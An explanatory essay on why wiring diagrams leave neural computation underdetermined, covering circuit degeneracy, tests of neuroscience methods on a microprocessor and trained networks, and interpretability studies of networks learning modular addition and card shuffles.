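### What a connectome leaves open

To simulate a nervous system, a modeller needs at least five kinds of information that a drawing of the connections doesn't supply.

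- The sign of each synapse, meaning whether it excites or inhibits. It helps to know which chemical the synapse releases, but the effect also depends on the receptors of the receiving cell. Glutamate usually excites neurons in the mammalian cortex, yet in the stomach circuit of the lobster it inhibits them.
- The strength of each synapse, to which its size is only a rough guide.
- The excitability of each neuron, which is how readily it responds to input. This depends largely on its ion channels, the pores that let charged atoms through the membrane, and ordinary electron microscope images don't show how many of each kind a cell has.
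- The time constants, which describe how quickly neurons and synapses respond and recover.
- Chemical modulation. Substances such as dopamine and serotonin can change the strengths, excitability and time constants of a whole circuit, so the same circuit may work differently from one minute to the next.

Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2017), in *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome*, call realistic models of spiking networks "necessarily underconstrained" even when they include the best available connectivity data. This matters because different plausible choices of the missing values can lead to different computations, even in a network of two neurons.

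### Two neurons that inhibit each other

Suppose neurons 1 and 2 inhibit each other with equal strength *g*, and receive inputs *I*₁ and *I*₂ from outside. Their activities *x*₁ and *x*₂ change according to

d*x*₁/d*t* = −*x*₁ − *g* tanh(*x*₂) + *I*₁

d*x*₂/d*t* = −*x*₂ − *g* tanh(*x*₁) + *I*₂

The first term on the right makes each activity fade when nothing sustains it. The S-shaped function tanh(*x*) is close to *x* when *x* is small and levels off at 1 and −1. Activity is measured relative to a resting level, so a neuron with a negative value is quieter and inhibits its partner less than usual.

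Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the rate of change of the difference *D* = *x*₁ − *x*₂. While the activities are small, d*D*/d*t* = −(1 − *g*)*D* + (*I*₁ − *I*₂), and if *g* is below 1, *D* settles at (*I*₁ − *I*₂)/(1 − *g*). With *g* = 0.5, the circuit amplifies small differences between the inputs by a factor of two, so inputs of 0.11 and 0.09, which differ by 0.02, produce activities that differ by about 0.04. When the inputs stop, *D* halves every 1.4 units of time, and the pair soon retains no trace of them.

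With *g* = 2, the factor −(1 − *g*) is +1, so any difference between the two neurons grows. The neuron with the larger input suppresses its partner, which then inhibits it less, and the difference keeps growing until tanh levels off. When the inputs are removed, the pair settles where *x*₁ = 2 tanh(*x*₁) and *x*₂ = −*x*₁, which gives about +1.9 and −1.9. It stays there indefinitely, so its state shows which input was larger. Small disturbances don't erase this memory. Reversing it by pushing the two neurons in opposite directions takes a push of more than about 0.53 on each. The circuit now works as a switch with a memory, although its wiring diagram hasn't changed.

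Measuring *g* alone would not distinguish the amplifier from the switch. Suppose *g* is 2 but each neuron is only a quarter as responsive, so that tanh(*x*) becomes tanh(*x*/4). For small activities the inhibition is then 2 × *x*/4 = 0.5*x*, and the pair again amplifies its input but retains no memory of it. A modulator that changed the neurons' responsiveness could therefore switch the pair between the two behaviors within the same animal. The synapses' sign also matters. If both excite and *g* is 0.5, the pair doubles the sum of its inputs and shrinks the difference by a third.

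Pairs like this, in which two neurons inhibit each other, help set the rhythm of the leech's heartbeat. In *Exploring the relationships between neuronal parameters and network activity*, Doloc-Mihu and Calabrese (2012) simulated a detailed model of such a pair. They varied eight properties of the membranes and synapses in all combinations, which gave more than 10 million versions of the pair. They sorted the results into ten groups, including pairs that were silent, pairs that spiked, and pairs whose two neurons behaved differently.

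### Twenty million versions of a lobster's circuit

Conversely, circuits with different parameters can produce the same behaviour, which biologists call degeneracy. The best-known demonstration comes from the stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of neurons that drives the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. One of its circuits produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three kinds of neuron (PD, LP and PY) fire bursts of spikes in that order about every second and a half. The circuit's connections are well known, and its output is easy to measure.

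Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) reduced the circuit to three model neurons and seven inhibitory synapses. They gave each synapse one of five or six strengths, from zero up to a value that practically fixes the voltage of the receiving cell. They used five versions of the PD cell (which in the model also stands for a pacemaker cell linked to it), five of LP and six of PY, all with different amounts of the various ion channels. With 135,000 ways to set the synapses and 150 ways to choose the neurons, there are 20,250,000 possible circuits. Simulating them all took a cluster of computers several months.

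About 20 per cent of the circuits produced bursts in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then applied a stricter test based on recordings from 99 lobsters. They measured 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts, and accepted a circuit only if every feature fell within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 per cent of the total.

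These circuits varied widely. All 150 combinations of neurons could produce a proper rhythm, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum. In one pair of circuits with nearly identical rhythms, all the conductances that Prinz and colleagues compared differed at least threefold. When they picked a circuit with a typical rhythm and kept only the circuits within 10 per cent of it on all 15 features, 633 remained, and most synapses still varied over the whole range.

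They also found circuits that had identical synapses but behaved differently. In one set of five, only the neurons' own properties differed. One circuit produced an acceptable rhythm, one produced the bursts in the wrong order, and one was irregular. In another, PY fired only on every second cycle, and in the last, LP fired steadily while the other cells were silent. These five circuits would have the same connectome, even if it included the exact strength of every synapse. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* describes a later version of the model, in which the rhythm survived changes to the synapses better than changes to the neurons. If that is true of other circuits, the properties about which connectomes give the least information are among the most important.

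Degeneracy has limits, though. Nearly 98 per cent of the circuits failed the stricter test. In 99.9 per cent of the successful circuits, the synapse from LP to PY was no stronger than 3 nanosiemens, on a scale that went up to 100, and this synapse is also weak in the animal. Otherwise, success depended mostly on how the values combined, since a strong synapse in one place could make up for a weak one elsewhere.

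Real lobsters may not vary as much as the models do. Simulating a working circuit doesn't prove that any animal has it, and Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues, in *Models wagging the dog*, questioned whether a database of models is an adequate way to settle the matter. Some of the models' variation is also in the wiring itself, because a synapse of zero strength is a missing synapse. And real circuits have to keep working when modulators alter them. Prinz and colleagues did not require this of their models, and doing so might exclude many of their solutions. But they also cite measurements showing that the same identified neuron can have several times as much of a given ion channel in one animal as in another. Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2010), in *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions*, point to evidence that neurons adjust their own channels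 and synapses to keep their activity near a target, which would let animals produce the same rhythm with different combinations of channels and synapses.

*Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* explains why degeneracy should be expected in general. A circuit has far more adjustable parameters than its output has independent features, so many settings must lead to much the same output. The article also describes how disturbing a circuit can expose these hidden differences in settings. Two circuits with the same rhythm may respond differently when an experimenter injects current into one cell, and the resulting shift in timing can reveal the strengths of the connections.

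### How much recording would settle the matter

If a circuit's wiring does not determine its activity, recording some of its neurons might supply the missing information. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) developed a theory of how many neurons one would have to record. They used pairs of artificial recurrent networks, in which neurons feed back to one another so that activity can outlast the input.

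One network, the teacher, stands for the brain, and the other, the student, stands for a scientist's model of it. The student is given the teacher's connections, as if from a perfect connectome, but not the properties of the teacher's individual neurons, such as how steeply each responds to input and how active it is without input. The investigators "record" some of the teacher's neurons and adjust the student's unknown properties until its corresponding neurons behave the same way. They then compare the unrecorded neurons in the two networks. If these also match, the connectome and the recordings together were enough to determine the whole network's activity.

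Without recordings, the connectome was often not enough to predict the teacher's activity. According to the abstract of the full paper, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, networks with the same connections that perform the same task can still differ in their dynamics. Recordings from a small subset of neurons could remove this ambiguity and make the student's activity match the teacher's. A student without the connectome failed to predict the activity of the unrecorded neurons.

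The pair with *g* = 2 shows why wiring and recording are more informative together. If an experimenter records only neuron 1, but knows its properties and the strength of its one incoming synapse, the first equation can be rearranged to tanh(*x*₂) = (*I*₁ − *x*₁ − d*x*₁/d*t*)/*g*, where everything on the right is known. If neuron 1 is resting at 1.915 without input, tanh(*x*₂) must be −0.957, so neuron 2 is at −1.915. The experimenter couldn't infer this without the wiring diagram, because neuron 1 might instead excite itself with strength 2. It would then also rest at 1.915, and neuron 2 might be doing nothing.

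The number of neurons to record depends on the dimensionality of the network's dynamics, which is roughly the number of independent patterns needed to describe its activity, and not on its total number of neurons. For example, if the activity of 1,000 neurons is always a mixture of three patterns, three numbers describe the whole network at any moment. Three numbers would still be enough if the network had another thousand neurons that mixed the same patterns. This is encouraging for anyone who has the connectome of a large brain but can record only a small part of it, if the brain's activity has few dimensions.

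Some neurons are more useful to record than others. Suppose a network's activity consists of two patterns, *u* and *v*. Neuron A follows *u*, neuron B follows 2*u*, and neuron C follows *u* + *v*. Once A is recorded, recording B adds no new information, but recording C reveals *v*. In a real circuit nobody knows the mixtures in advance, but experimenters could use Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory to estimate which neurons would most improve the predictions and record those next.

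They tested the theory on several teachers, two of which used wiring from real connectomes: the circuit that controls movement in fly larvae, and the one that tracks which way an adult fly is facing. The teachers' activity was still simulated. Each student was also the same kind of network as its teacher, so some setting of its parameters was bound to give a perfect match. For a model of a real brain, there may be no such setting, because the equations may leave out something that matters and the connectome may contain errors. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, found that for simulations built from the fly's wiring, prediction is more likely to succeed when neurons are sparsely connected, as they are in brains.

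A student that predicted every neuron's activity would only reproduce what the first network does, so someone would still have to interpret the student to explain the algorithm. More than one interpretation may be possible, even if every number in the network is readable.

### Networks trained on the same task

Prinz and colleagues chose their parameters from a grid, but brains get many of theirs from learning. Another way to study degeneracy is therefore to train the same network repeatedly from different random starting weights and compare the results. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that even a network of two neurons learned several distinct solutions to one task, depending on its initial connections. Some networks that performed equally well in training behaved differently on inputs outside the training range.

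Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured such differences in 3,400 networks. Each network learned one of four tasks: holding bits in memory, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, producing waves of a given frequency, or keeping track of a position from speed and direction. In the basic experiments, Huang and colleagues trained 50 networks of 128 neurons on each task and compared them in three ways.

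For behaviour, they made the trials or delays twice as long as in training and measured how much the networks' errors varied. For dynamics, they fitted a rule to each network's activity that predicts each moment from the one before, and compared the rules. For weights, they found the best way to pair up two networks' neurons, then measured the distance between their tables of connection strengths. The pairing is necessary because neurons are numbered arbitrarily, and two identical networks with different numbering would otherwise look unrelated.

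Making a task harder, for instance by adding more bits to remember, made the networks' dynamics more alike and their weights less alike. Huang and colleagues explain the first effect by arguing that a harder problem can be solved in fewer ways. They attribute the second partly to training, which moves the weights further from their random starting points when the task is harder and leaves them further from each other. If brains work like this, the activity of two animals that have mastered a demanding skill may be more alike than their wiring, and a detailed map of one animal's synapses would be a poor guide to the other's.

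But larger networks were more alike in all three respects, as long as Huang and colleagues held constant how strongly training reshaped the networks' internal representations. Training with a penalty that favoured fewer connections or simpler patterns of connection also made networks more alike in all three respects. Brains are large and sparsely connected, which might make them less degenerate than small artificial networks. We can't tell from these experiments which effect would be stronger in an animal. The networks all learned by the error-reducing rule from machine learning, and their tasks were far simpler than everyday animal behaviour.

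Brains also have to save energy and tolerate noise, which could narrow the range of possible solutions. *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026) studies one of the simplest memory tasks, in which a network receives a number and has to reproduce it after a delay. Its activity during the delay is unrestricted. To keep the connection weights small, the best solution for all but short delays is a single pattern of activity that sustains itself until the output is due. To keep activity low, a nearly optimal solution is a long chain, in which a faint signal passes from one stage to the next and grows just in time to be read. The chain needs large weights and is very sensitive to noise. Knowing whether evolution favoured small weights or low activity would therefore help to predict which solution a brain uses, though the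 theory applies exactly only to a simplified network whose outputs are proportional to its inputs.

### Using wiring to exclude explanations

A wiring diagram can still rule out some computations. Suppose the inhibiting pair loses one of its two synapses, so that neuron 1 inhibits neuron 2 but not the reverse. After the inputs stop, neuron 1's activity decays to zero, and then neuron 2's does too. No value of *g* lets this circuit hold a memory. Someone who found only one synapse on the wiring diagram could therefore reject the memory hypothesis without measuring any synaptic strengths, assuming that the neurons have no memory of their own.

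Anatomists have applied this reasoning to real tissue. Klinger, Motta and colleagues (2021), in *Cellular connectomes as arbiters of local circuit models in the cerebral cortex*, mention that wiring data was used to choose between competing models of how the mouse retina detects the direction of movement. They wanted to know whether such data could also be used to choose between models of the cortex, where researchers often disagree about both what a circuit computes and how.

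Klinger and colleagues chose the barrel, a cluster of about 2,000 neurons in the part of the mouse cortex that handles touch, and seven models of how such a circuit might work. Two had random connections, and in one of these the connections became rarer with distance. One had layers, like the networks used in machine learning, and another had chains of neuron groups that set each other off in turn. Two were designed for particular jobs, one to hold a stimulus steady and the other to respond selectively to it. In the last, a learning rule based on the timing of spikes had shaped the connections. Existing data excluded some models in their pure form. A strictly layered network has no connections that run both ways, but between 15 and 35 per cent of the connections between excitatory cells in a barrel do. They therefore adjusted the models to fit what was known and asked whether a full connectome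 could be used to tell the adjusted versions apart.

They summarised each connectome with six statistics. Four measure how often connections run both ways, relative to chance. If each neuron connects to 20 per cent of the others at random, 20 per cent of its connections will run both ways, so a measured figure of 30 per cent gives a score of 1.5. The fifth measures how common closed loops of five connections are, and the sixth measures whether neurons with many inputs also have many outputs. To identify an unknown connectome, they generated thousands of artificial ones from the seven models and kept those with similar statistics. They repeated this, requiring a closer match each time. If nearly all the remaining connectomes came from one model, that model was the most likely source.

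The method picked the right model every time when the connectome was complete and free of errors. It remained highly accurate with only 10 per cent of the neurons and errors in a quarter of the connections among them, as long as those neurons came from across the whole barrel. Tracing only that tenth would cut the human work from about 180,000 hours to 18,000. Mapping a small block completely worked much worse. A cube 150 micrometres across, an eighth of the barrel, gave 67 per cent accuracy, and a cube 100 micrometres across gave 17 per cent, barely better than the 14 per cent expected from guessing among the seven models.

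All the connectomes in these tests came from the models themselves, so one of the seven was always right. When Klinger and colleagues removed the right model from the list, the method favoured one or two of the most similar remaining models and gave no sign that the right one was missing. Rejections were more trustworthy, because the models that received no support were almost always those least like the true one. Moritz Helmstaedter, who led the work with Fabian Theis, emphasises using the method to reject models in the Max Planck Society's *Wiring diagrams can shed light on how brains operate*, saying it would be "a dream come true" to discard old ideas about the brain and concentrate on the rest.

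Distinguishing between models of a circuit is also easier than identifying what the circuit computes. Klinger and colleagues found that layered networks, random networks and chains could all learn to tell patterns apart, so identifying one of these designs would not reveal what the circuit was for. Some designs were more specific. The one for holding a stimulus steady and the one for selective responses could not perform each other's function.

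In their last experiment, Klinger and colleagues trained some networks to recognise textures and others to memorise sequences. All the networks began fully connected, and during training the researchers repeatedly deleted the weakest connections until 24 per cent were left, about the same proportion as in a barrel. The six statistics were not enough to tell the two groups apart reliably. After the researchers discarded the weaker half of the remaining connections, the same statistics were enough to identify the task with 85 per cent accuracy. However, there were only four networks for each task, and the researchers knew the exact connection strengths, which they would not with a real connectome.

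## Tests on systems whose workings are known

Klinger and colleagues could score their method because they had made the test connectomes themselves and knew which model each one came from. Researchers can check other methods the same way, by applying them to a system that is already understood and comparing the results with the known answer. Jonas, in *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, explains that such tests are needed because neuroscientists can't be sure their analyses will be useful until they have the data, and can't be sure the data will be useful until they have tested the analyses. They can avoid this circularity by testing the analyses on a machine that people designed and therefore understand.

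### A games console as a laboratory animal

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502. This processor and a nearly identical version ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and the Atari games console. A group called Visual6502 had already made the equivalent of its connectome. The group dissolved the casing in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon under a light microscope, and used software and human labelling to trace 3,510 transistors (electrical switches in which one terminal controls the current between two others) and the wires between them. It inferred another 1,018 simpler transistors, which did not show up in the photographs, from the surrounding circuit.

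Engineers know exactly how a transistor responds to its inputs, so the chip has none of the unknowns that make a brain's connectome hard to simulate. The simulation gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, and it is accurate enough to run commercial games. Jonas and Kording used Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as three "behaviours" and simulated ten seconds of each. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play and had no joystick hardware, so the chip only started the games up.

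Jonas and Kording could also judge how close each analysis came to a good explanation, because they had the description of the chip that computer science students learn. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next. An instruction might be to add the numbers in two registers, which are small stores that hold one byte each. The arithmetic unit adds them with a row of one-bit adders, each of which applies the column rule for binary numbers. Each adder consists of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors.

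To analyze the chip's wiring, Jonas and Kording used an algorithm they had published in 2015 that sorts neurons into types by their connections. They applied it to the part of the chip that contains three of the registers. One of the resulting groups consisted of transistors that store values in step with the chip's clock. Two others mostly worked as inverters, which turn on into off and off into on, and another controlled how the registers exchange data with a shared set of wires. The groups reflect real differences in what the transistors do, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and nobody could learn from the groups that the chip follows instructions. Jonas and Kording knew of no algorithm that could infer much more about function from anatomy than this kind of sorting does.

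In an ablation test, Jonas and Kording forced each transistor to stay on, one at a time, and checked whether the chip still drew the first picture of each of three games. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference, and for 1,560 it stopped all three games. Another 200 stopped two games and 186 stopped only one. (These published figures add up to one more than the number of transistors.) The transistors that stopped only one game belong to circuits with simple jobs, such as adders, which any program can use, so an investigator would be wrong to conclude that some of them are specific to Donkey Kong.

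A faulty binary adder shows how the mistake arises. Suppose a stuck transistor makes the third column from the right always send a carry to the fourth. Adding 37 and 5 still gives 42, because this sum needs that carry anyway, but adding 37 and 2 gives 47 instead of 39. If one game needs the first sum when it starts up and another needs the second, the transistor will look specific to the second game, although its function is to carry. The rules of the games are in the programs that the chip reads from memory, not in its wiring, so even a perfect analysis of the wiring could not have revealed them.

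Neuroscientists often describe a neuron by its tuning, meaning how its firing rate depends on some property of the stimulus, such as the orientation of a line. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike, and compared each transistor's rate with the brightness of the pixel the chip had last displayed. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. Jonas and Kording looked at five of these and knew from the chip's design that none had a direct role in setting the brightness. They suspect that the tuning reflects different stages of the game. If the screen is dark while the game is starting up and bright afterwards, any transistor that switches more often in the second stage will appear to be tuned to bright pixels.

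They then looked for correlations among 64 transistors during the first tenth of a second of Space Invaders. Most pairs were barely correlated, as they would be if the transistors acted independently, but the number that switched on together did not match what independent transistors would produce. Recordings from neurons show the same combination, and neuroscientists often hope to use it to learn how the neurons interact. Three units are enough to produce it. If A and B are independent and each is on at random half the time, and C is on when exactly one of them is, then any two of the three are uncorrelated, but all three are never on together. Independent units would all be on together an eighth of the time.

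Jonas and Kording also averaged the switching within five regions of the chip, much as a large electrode or a brain scanner averages the activity of many cells. The averages had rhythms that differed between regions and looked like those in real brain signals, but the rhythms were by-products of the computation. To find out which regions influence which, they used Granger causality, a test of whether one region's past activity helps predict another's future activity. It correctly indicated that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps the results of arithmetic. But it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers when the chip ran Pitfall, and when the chip ran Donkey Kong it wrongly indicated that two independent parts of the decoder communicate.

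The last analysis covered all 3,510 transistors at once. It approximated the activity of transistor *i* at time *t* as *w*ᵢ₁*h*₁(*t*) + *w*ᵢ₂*h*₂(*t*) + … + *w*ᵢ₆*h*₆(*t*), where all transistors share the same six patterns *h*, and no weight *w* or pattern value is negative. Jonas and Kording set the number of patterns by hand, choosing six because that gave the most interpretable result. They then compared the patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. One pattern followed the chip's clock, another the opposite phase of the clock, and a third the switch between reading from memory and writing to it. In a study of a brain, this would usually count as evidence that these variables matter to the brain. All three findings were true, but they reveal very little about how the chip processes information.

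### Is the chip a fair test?

Unlike this chip, brains evolved. Their cells are noisy and come in hundreds of types, a typical neuron has far more inputs than a transistor, and healthy regions can sometimes take over from damaged ones. Jonas and Kording agree that generalising from one to the other calls for scepticism. But they argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand, and they see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on brains.

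This reply is only partly convincing, because a method can suit brains without suiting chips. A transistor in an adder serves whichever program is running, while a cell in the visual cortex normally gets signals from the eyes throughout the animal's life, so its tuning may be a better guide to its function. Jonas and Kording concede that tuning is arguably easier to justify in brains, though they suspect that brain areas may only appear specialised. Still, the chip shows that a machine can have brain-like rhythms, tuning and correlations that have little to do with how it works, so finding them in a brain is not enough to support a claim about the brain's algorithm.

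Jonas and Kording largely accept that the games were poor stimuli. If the chip had repeated a single operation, they would have learned more from breaking transistors. They reply that neuroscientists have the same problem, since even a simple laboratory task involves attention and many other processes, and nobody can load a custom program into an animal.

Another objection is that single transistors are the wrong parts to break. Jonas and Kording reply that single cells do matter in small nervous systems. Removing individual neurons in *C. elegans*, or the H1 neuron in the fly, can markedly change behaviour. Breaking something larger, such as the console's whole graphics chip, might show roughly which parts do what, but they regard knowing where a function is carried out as only a first step towards understanding it. The corresponding passages of the 2016 preprint, *Could a neuroscientist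 understand a microprocessor?*, don't include the points about custom programs, small nervous systems and the graphics chip, so they may have added them in answer to critics.

In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Jonas and Kording think that better theory would have helped most. Someone who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one. Their view is close to Marr's warning about inferring algorithms from recordings.

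### Artificial networks as a test system

Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposes these networks as a test system that has more in common with a brain. Networks trained to recognise objects, for example, can predict some of the activity in the visual cortex of primates. Because investigators have complete access to such a network, they can't blame a failed analysis on an unrecorded region or an unmeasured chemical.

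Lindsay wants researchers to grade each method by what its results lead to. Results that nobody can interpret get the lowest grade. Results that give some intuition but are too vague to act on rank next, followed by results clear enough to suggest a new experiment. The highest grade is for results that suggest an experiment which then confirms them.

Lindsay's example is a network that recognises handwritten digits in images with different kinds of visual noise. An experimenter can use demixed PCA to look for patterns of activity that depend on either the digit or the noise, but not both. If the noise patterns it finds play no part in recognising the digit, removing them from the network's activity should improve its accuracy, and the experimenter can check whether it does. Lindsay reports no such tests of her own, but she cites several earlier studies that tested trained networks. They found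 that sharply tuned neurons mattered much less for performance than neuroscientists tend to assume, and that strong tuning sometimes went with worse performance.

Methods can also be tested on a network or artificial data built around a chosen mechanism, to see whether they recover it. Lindsay accepts that this is a standard part of developing methods, but she prefers trained networks because nobody knows how they work. People who know the answer may steer towards it without noticing. They also tend to build in simple mechanisms, which favours methods that find simple mechanisms, while a trained network may use something nobody has thought of. These are good reasons to distrust a method's success on such tests, but they matter less when it fails. Knowing the answer also makes it easy to catch a method that gives a wrong answer with high confidence, as Klinger and colleagues did with their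 own method when they removed the right model from the list.

Some methods are hard to test on artificial networks. Most of these networks have no internal noise, for example, so experimenters would have to add some to study how noise is shared between neurons, and the result would depend on how they added it.

### How networks learn to add on a clock

Small networks trained on mathematical problems are an intermediate case between the chip and the brain. Nobody designs their mechanism, but mathematicians understand the problems so well that investigators can hope to recognise whatever solution a network learns. Researchers most often use modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 7 is 3, because 15 is 3 more than 12. Researchers usually train networks with a larger number in place of 12, such as 59. The networks often memorise the training examples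 first and only much later begin to answer new ones correctly, which researchers call grokking.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, recount earlier attempts to explain what networks trained on modular addition learn. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues examined small transformers, the type of network behind large language models, and concluded that the network places each number on a circle and adds the angles. Researchers later called this method the Clock.

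With 12 hours, each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240° and 7 is at 210°. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which are about −0.5 and −0.866 for 8, and −0.866 and −0.5 for 7. The rules of trigonometry give the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

cos(240° + 210°) = (−0.5)(−0.866) − (−0.866)(−0.5) = 0

sin(240° + 210°) = (−0.866)(−0.866) + (−0.5)(−0.5) = 1

The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90°, which is the position of 3.

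To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate a score equal to the cosine of the angle between it and the result. The right answer, 3, scores 1, but its neighbours 2 and 4 score nearly as high, at 0.87. So the network repeats the calculation with circles on which the numbers are further apart. If each hour is 150° instead of 30°, the neighbours score −0.87. Adding the scores from the two circles gives 2 for the right answer and 0 for its neighbours. The best wrong answers are now 1 and 5, which each have a total score of 1. Nanda and colleagues found between three and eight such circles, or frequencies, in their networks.

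Later in 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues reported that networks trained with different settings used another method, which the team called the Pizza. It averages the two points on the circle and needs no multiplication. The average of the points for 8 and 7 is at 225°, halfway between them, and doubling this gives 450°, or 90° again. For 11 and 4, which also add up to 3, the average is in the opposite direction, at 45°, and doubling this gives 90° too. But the average of 11 and 4 is much closer to the centre of the circle, and for numbers on opposite sides of the clock it is exactly at the centre, so it has no direction. The Pizza therefore works best when the two numbers are close together. Zhong and colleagues also found both methods in the same network.

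These findings seemed to contradict the hope that networks trained on the same problem arrive at the same solution. McCracken and colleagues argued in May 2025 that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one more abstract algorithm, which resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem lets us identify a number by its remainders. A number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 must be on both of the lists 3, 10, 17 … and 10, 23, 36 …, and only 10 is. A prime number like 59 can't be split into smaller factors in this way. McCracken and colleagues proposed that neurons instead respond to groups of numbers that are close together on the circle for their frequency, and that the right answer is the number that the groups for all the frequencies have in common. Their theory predicts that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the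 modulus, which matched what they found in networks trained on many different moduli.

In December 2025, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues went further in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, arguing that the Clock does not arise in practice. They downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, the inputs to the neurons for a given frequency lay almost entirely on a flat disc, as they would if the network added the two points. The neurons in both were also most active when the two numbers were close together, which was supposed to distinguish the Pizza from the Clock. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results. Another design, which receives the two numbers side by side, produced a doughnut-shaped surface instead, but the team points out that the disc is a flattened version of the doughnut.

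The two 2025 papers are largely by the same people, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Researchers could read every weight in these tiny networks, yet the accepted account of what the networks do changed several times in under three years. The finding that the networks represent numbers by waves of a few frequencies survived each change.

Three papers from 2026 build on this. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* finds that a network's random starting weights determine which frequencies its neurons adopt, so the same learning rule can produce networks with different sets of circles. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* reports that a network that generates images of the answer combines waves by the same trigonometric rules. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* introduces a measure of how far a network's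 internal features depend only on the sum of the two numbers. It averages each feature over all pairs with the same sum and calculates how much of the variation remains. A pure Clock feature, such as the cosine of the combined angle, scores 1, while the sum of two cosines, one for each number, scores 0 because the averaging cancels it out.

### Two explanations of shuffling

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of operations in which doing one after another always gives an operation in the set, and each can be undone. Shuffles of a few cards form another group, in which doing two shuffles in the opposite order can give a different result. Researchers trained small networks to take two shuffles and output the single shuffle that has the same effect, but then disagreed about how the networks do it.

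*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed a single algorithm for all groups. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment and rejected that conclusion. It describes the proposed algorithm as follows. The network represents each shuffle by a matrix, a square table of numbers, and multiplies the matrices for shuffles *a* and *b*. It then multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes a candidate answer *c*, and adds up the diagonal of the final matrix. This total is largest when *c* is the right answer, because undoing *c* then exactly undoes the combined effect of *a* and *b*.

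Stander and colleagues reported a different mechanism in networks trained on shuffles of five and six cards. Its simplest part tracks whether a shuffle is even or odd, meaning whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps to produce. Combining two even shuffles or two odd ones gives an even shuffle, and combining one of each gives an odd one. Suppose a neuron receives +1 if the first shuffle is even and −1 if it is odd, and the reverse for the second. If the two match, the inputs cancel and the neuron is inactive. If the first is even and the second odd, the total is 2 and the neuron is active. If the first is odd and the second even, the total is −2, which the network's activation function turns into 0. The neuron is then inactive just as it is for a match, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed to tell the two cases apart. Every network they trained had at least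 two neurons for this.

Other neurons check whether a given card ends up in a given position. For example, a neuron that checks whether the card in position 1 ends up in position 5 adds 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on where the first shuffle puts the card. It then subtracts the number for the position whose card the second shuffle moves to position 5. If the first shuffle puts the card in position 2 and the second moves the card in position 2 to position 5, the result is 2 − 2 = 0. If the second shuffle moves the card in position 4 there instead, the result is 2 − (−2) = 4 and the neuron becomes active, which means that the card is certainly not in position 5. Twenty-five such checks, one for each card and position, are enough to identify any shuffle of five cards. The set of shuffles that pass a given check is called a coset.

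The two explanations are easy to confuse because they can predict the same scores. Suppose the right answer puts five cards in the order 2 3 1 5 4 and a candidate puts them in the order 2 3 1 4 5. They agree in three positions, so counting shared checks gives the candidate a score of 3. With the simplest matrices, which contain a 1 for each card's move and 0 elsewhere, the diagonal also adds up to 3. The right answer gets 5 either way. Chughtai and colleagues had cited the correlation between the network's scores and these diagonal totals as evidence for matrix multiplication, but it fits both explanations.

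Stander and colleagues therefore looked for results that only one account predicts. More than 99 per cent of the neurons in their 228 networks responded to cosets to some degree. Removing the others left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-card networks. The team found no sign of the matrices or their multiplication, except in the simple case of even and odd. Reversing the sign of the signals from one of the two shuffles reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both had no effect, as expected if the signals have to cancel.

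The most telling test was to replace the activation function. Under the proposed explanation, all that matters is whether a total is zero, so the network loses information when it turns negative totals into zero. Taking the absolute value would keep that information, so a network should do better with it even without having trained on it. Accuracy became perfect, and the average error fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. It is hard to see why this change would help if the network were multiplying matrices.

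In 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues sought a unified account of networks that learn group operations, and McCracken and colleagues later tried to connect shuffling with addition. The sets of nearby numbers in McCracken's theory are a looser kind of coset, so McCracken and colleagues treat the findings on both problems as instances of one approach. This shared approach is more abstract than the one Chughtai and colleagues proposed, and whether two networks run "the same algorithm" depends on how detailed the description is.

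### Thousands of explanations for one small network

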